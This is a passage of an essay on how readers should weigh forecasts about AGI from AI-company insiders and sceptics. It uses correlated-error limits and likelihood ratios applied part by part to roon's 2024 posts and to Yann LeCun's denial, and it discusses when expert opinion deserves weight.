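| 0.5 | 2.0 |

The correlations are assumptions, because nobody seems to have measured how closely insiders' errors match. Some evidence suggests they are well below 1. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. But even a small correlation greatly reduces how much information additional people provide. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision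 and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out the general theory and called the upper limits "remarkably low". In this formula the limit is 1 ÷ r, so at a correlation of 0.3 a million people would count as only about 3.3 independent ones.

Ten people at that correlation count as 2.7 independent people, and the other 1,124 signatories together add only about 0.6. One equally accurate person whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add 1. A reader who has heard from ten employees of American AI companies would therefore do better to consult a Chinese engineer or a chip designer than an eleventh employee.

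The correlation in the formula is between people's errors, not their opinions. A thousand astronomers agree about the date of the next eclipse because they are all right, and the formula is no reason to doubt them. The formula matters when people could all be wrong for the same reason, as insiders might be if one shared assumption about scaling failed.

As a rough guide, if each voice has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, the equivalent of 3.3 independent voices multiplies the odds by 1.3^3.3, or about 2.4, which raises a reader's probability from 30% to about 50%. Ten independent voices would raise it from 30% to 86%.

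### roon's statement, part by part

roon's posts of early 2024 contain no dates or tests, so a reader has to supply them. Armstrong and Sotala recommend this for any vague prediction, and warn against choosing a version that makes a disliked argument look silly or a favourite one look safe.

Every part in the table starts at 30% to make the effect of roon's word easy to compare. The ratios are judgements, and readers may reasonably choose different ones. LEAP uses the demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms top professionals in every office occupation.

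| Part | Date and test | What his job could teach him | Ratio | From 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is accelerating | By early 2026, time horizons double clearly faster than every seven months | A lot, because he could compare unreleased models with earlier ones | 3 | 56% |
| OpenAI's people are replaceable | By early 2026, another company matches OpenAI's best model | A fair amount about colleagues, less about rivals | 2 | 46% |
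| Present methods are enough | By the end of 2030, a system that extends them meets LEAP's definition | Whether they were still working, but not how far they would go | 1.5 | 39% |
| Someone will build AGI | By the end of 2035, any system meets LEAP's definition | A little, since money, chips and laws also matter | 1.3 | 36% |
| Nobody can prevent it | AGI arrives by 2035 despite a treaty that the United States and China enforce | Almost nothing | 1 | 30% |

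Events have since borne out the parts he was best placed to judge. By January 2026 METR's estimates of the doubling time were clearly below seven months, and the leading American companies are now rarely more than a few months apart. (A rival's success shows that others could replace OpenAI, but roon may have meant only that half its staff could finish the job.)

He may also have known something useful about methods. OpenAI kept its first reasoning model secret for ten months before announcing it in September 2024, so the model existed when he posted. Nothing in the posts shows that he knew about it, but an outsider certainly didn't. But "pretty much nothing needs to change course" is so vague that a supporter could call almost any new technique part of the same course. The test in the table is also somewhat vague, so a careful reader would list in advance which techniques count.

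His claim about control deserves the least weight. He argued that if he felt no control, everyone else certainly shouldn't, which assumes that an OpenAI employee has more control than anyone outside. An employee has more influence over the next model, but a president or a chipmaker has other kinds of power. Axios reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, and that the Trump administration took on an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. That role falls far short of stopping AGI, but it gives someone outside the labs some control.

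roon himself later softened the claim, and Mowshowitz thought that he could perhaps slow AGI down if he put his mind to it.

That part may never be tested, because the two governments may never sign such a treaty. Readers would then have to judge it by the arguments about rivals, chips and inspections, and roon's job adds no weight to those.

A statement made of several parts can't be more likely to be true than its least likely part. Someone who accepted all of roon's posts because he turned out to be right about acceleration would be using the evidence for that claim to support another for which they had no evidence.

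### A sceptic's confident denial

The reader treats a denial the same way, but divides the odds by the ratio. A denial with a ratio of 4 lowers a 30% probability to about 10%, and one with a ratio of 1.3 lowers it to about 25%.

Yann LeCun denies that scaling up language models will produce human-level AI. His claim is about a method rather than a date, so the table's date and test for present methods also apply to it, except that he expects the answer to be no.

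LeCun understands the methods as well as almost anyone, but he hasn't seen OpenAI's and Anthropic's unpublished work, and he has had no more feedback about AGI than roon has. His doubts about language models were stronger evidence when he worked at Meta, because they were awkward for an employer that was spending heavily on those models. He has since founded AMI Labs to try a different approach, and he gains if investors share his doubts. That doesn't make them false or insincere, since he held them before he had a company to promote. But he would now be expected to repeat them whatever happened, so each repetition adds very little evidence.

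A ratio of 1.5 seems fair for LeCun's view as a whole. roon's statement raised the reader's estimate for present methods from 30% to 39%, and LeCun's denial lowers it back to 30%, so these confident claims from two famous people should leave the estimate unchanged.

Claims that something will never happen need particular care, because they can be disproved by a single event but never confirmed. Armstrong and Sotala quote one such claim from an insider, a Boeing engineer who said of the 247, which held ten people, "There will never be a bigger plane built."

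### Is this unfair to insiders?

One objection is that discounting insiders means ignoring the best-informed people in the world. That would be a serious mistake on some questions. Insiders predicted AI's recent abilities better than most outsiders did, and roon was right about acceleration.

Some philosophers would discount experts much further, but experts' reliability varies by field. A review that Kahneman and Klein discuss found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Mizrahi therefore goes too far in arguing, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, that experts suffer from much the same biases as novices and that under uncertainty their judgements are not significantly likelier to be true. People can also misuse evidence of experts' failures, which doesn't make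 anyone else's forecasts strong. Tetlock recalls that his own findings were cited by Michael Gove, who campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union, when so many experts opposed leaving.

Who is best informed depends on the question. Tetlock said that the experts who had been most accurate about the Iraq War were specialists in the region (Long Now Foundation, 2007). On whether governments could halt AGI, the nearest equivalents are people who have negotiated arms treaties or inspected weapons sites, and very few of them work at AI companies.

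If an insider with shares says that AGI is near, her financial interest can at most make her statement uninformative. An uninformative statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave a reader's estimate unchanged, and a reader who lowers the estimate because she said it has made an error. Some object that considering shares and status means judging the person instead of the argument, which would be true if readers treated a motive as a disproof.

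Readers should also judge the argument itself when they can follow it. Goldman separates statements that only experts can check from those that anyone can, and notes that even in a technical dispute a listener can notice whether each side answers the other's points. Quick, polished answers are a less reliable sign of expertise, because people can practise them.

When someone makes a claim outside their own field, Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining the same argument coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If the argument becomes more or less convincing, the reader was responding to who made it. This test applies to AI engineers' claims about treaties, which are outside their field.

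An insider's motives matter when readers can't check the evidence for a claim. Pachocki's forecast rests on internal results that outsiders can't inspect, so readers have to judge it largely by his position and incentives. Amodei's argument that authoritarian states would ignore a halt depends on how those states behave, which anyone can study, so its strength doesn't depend on who makes it.
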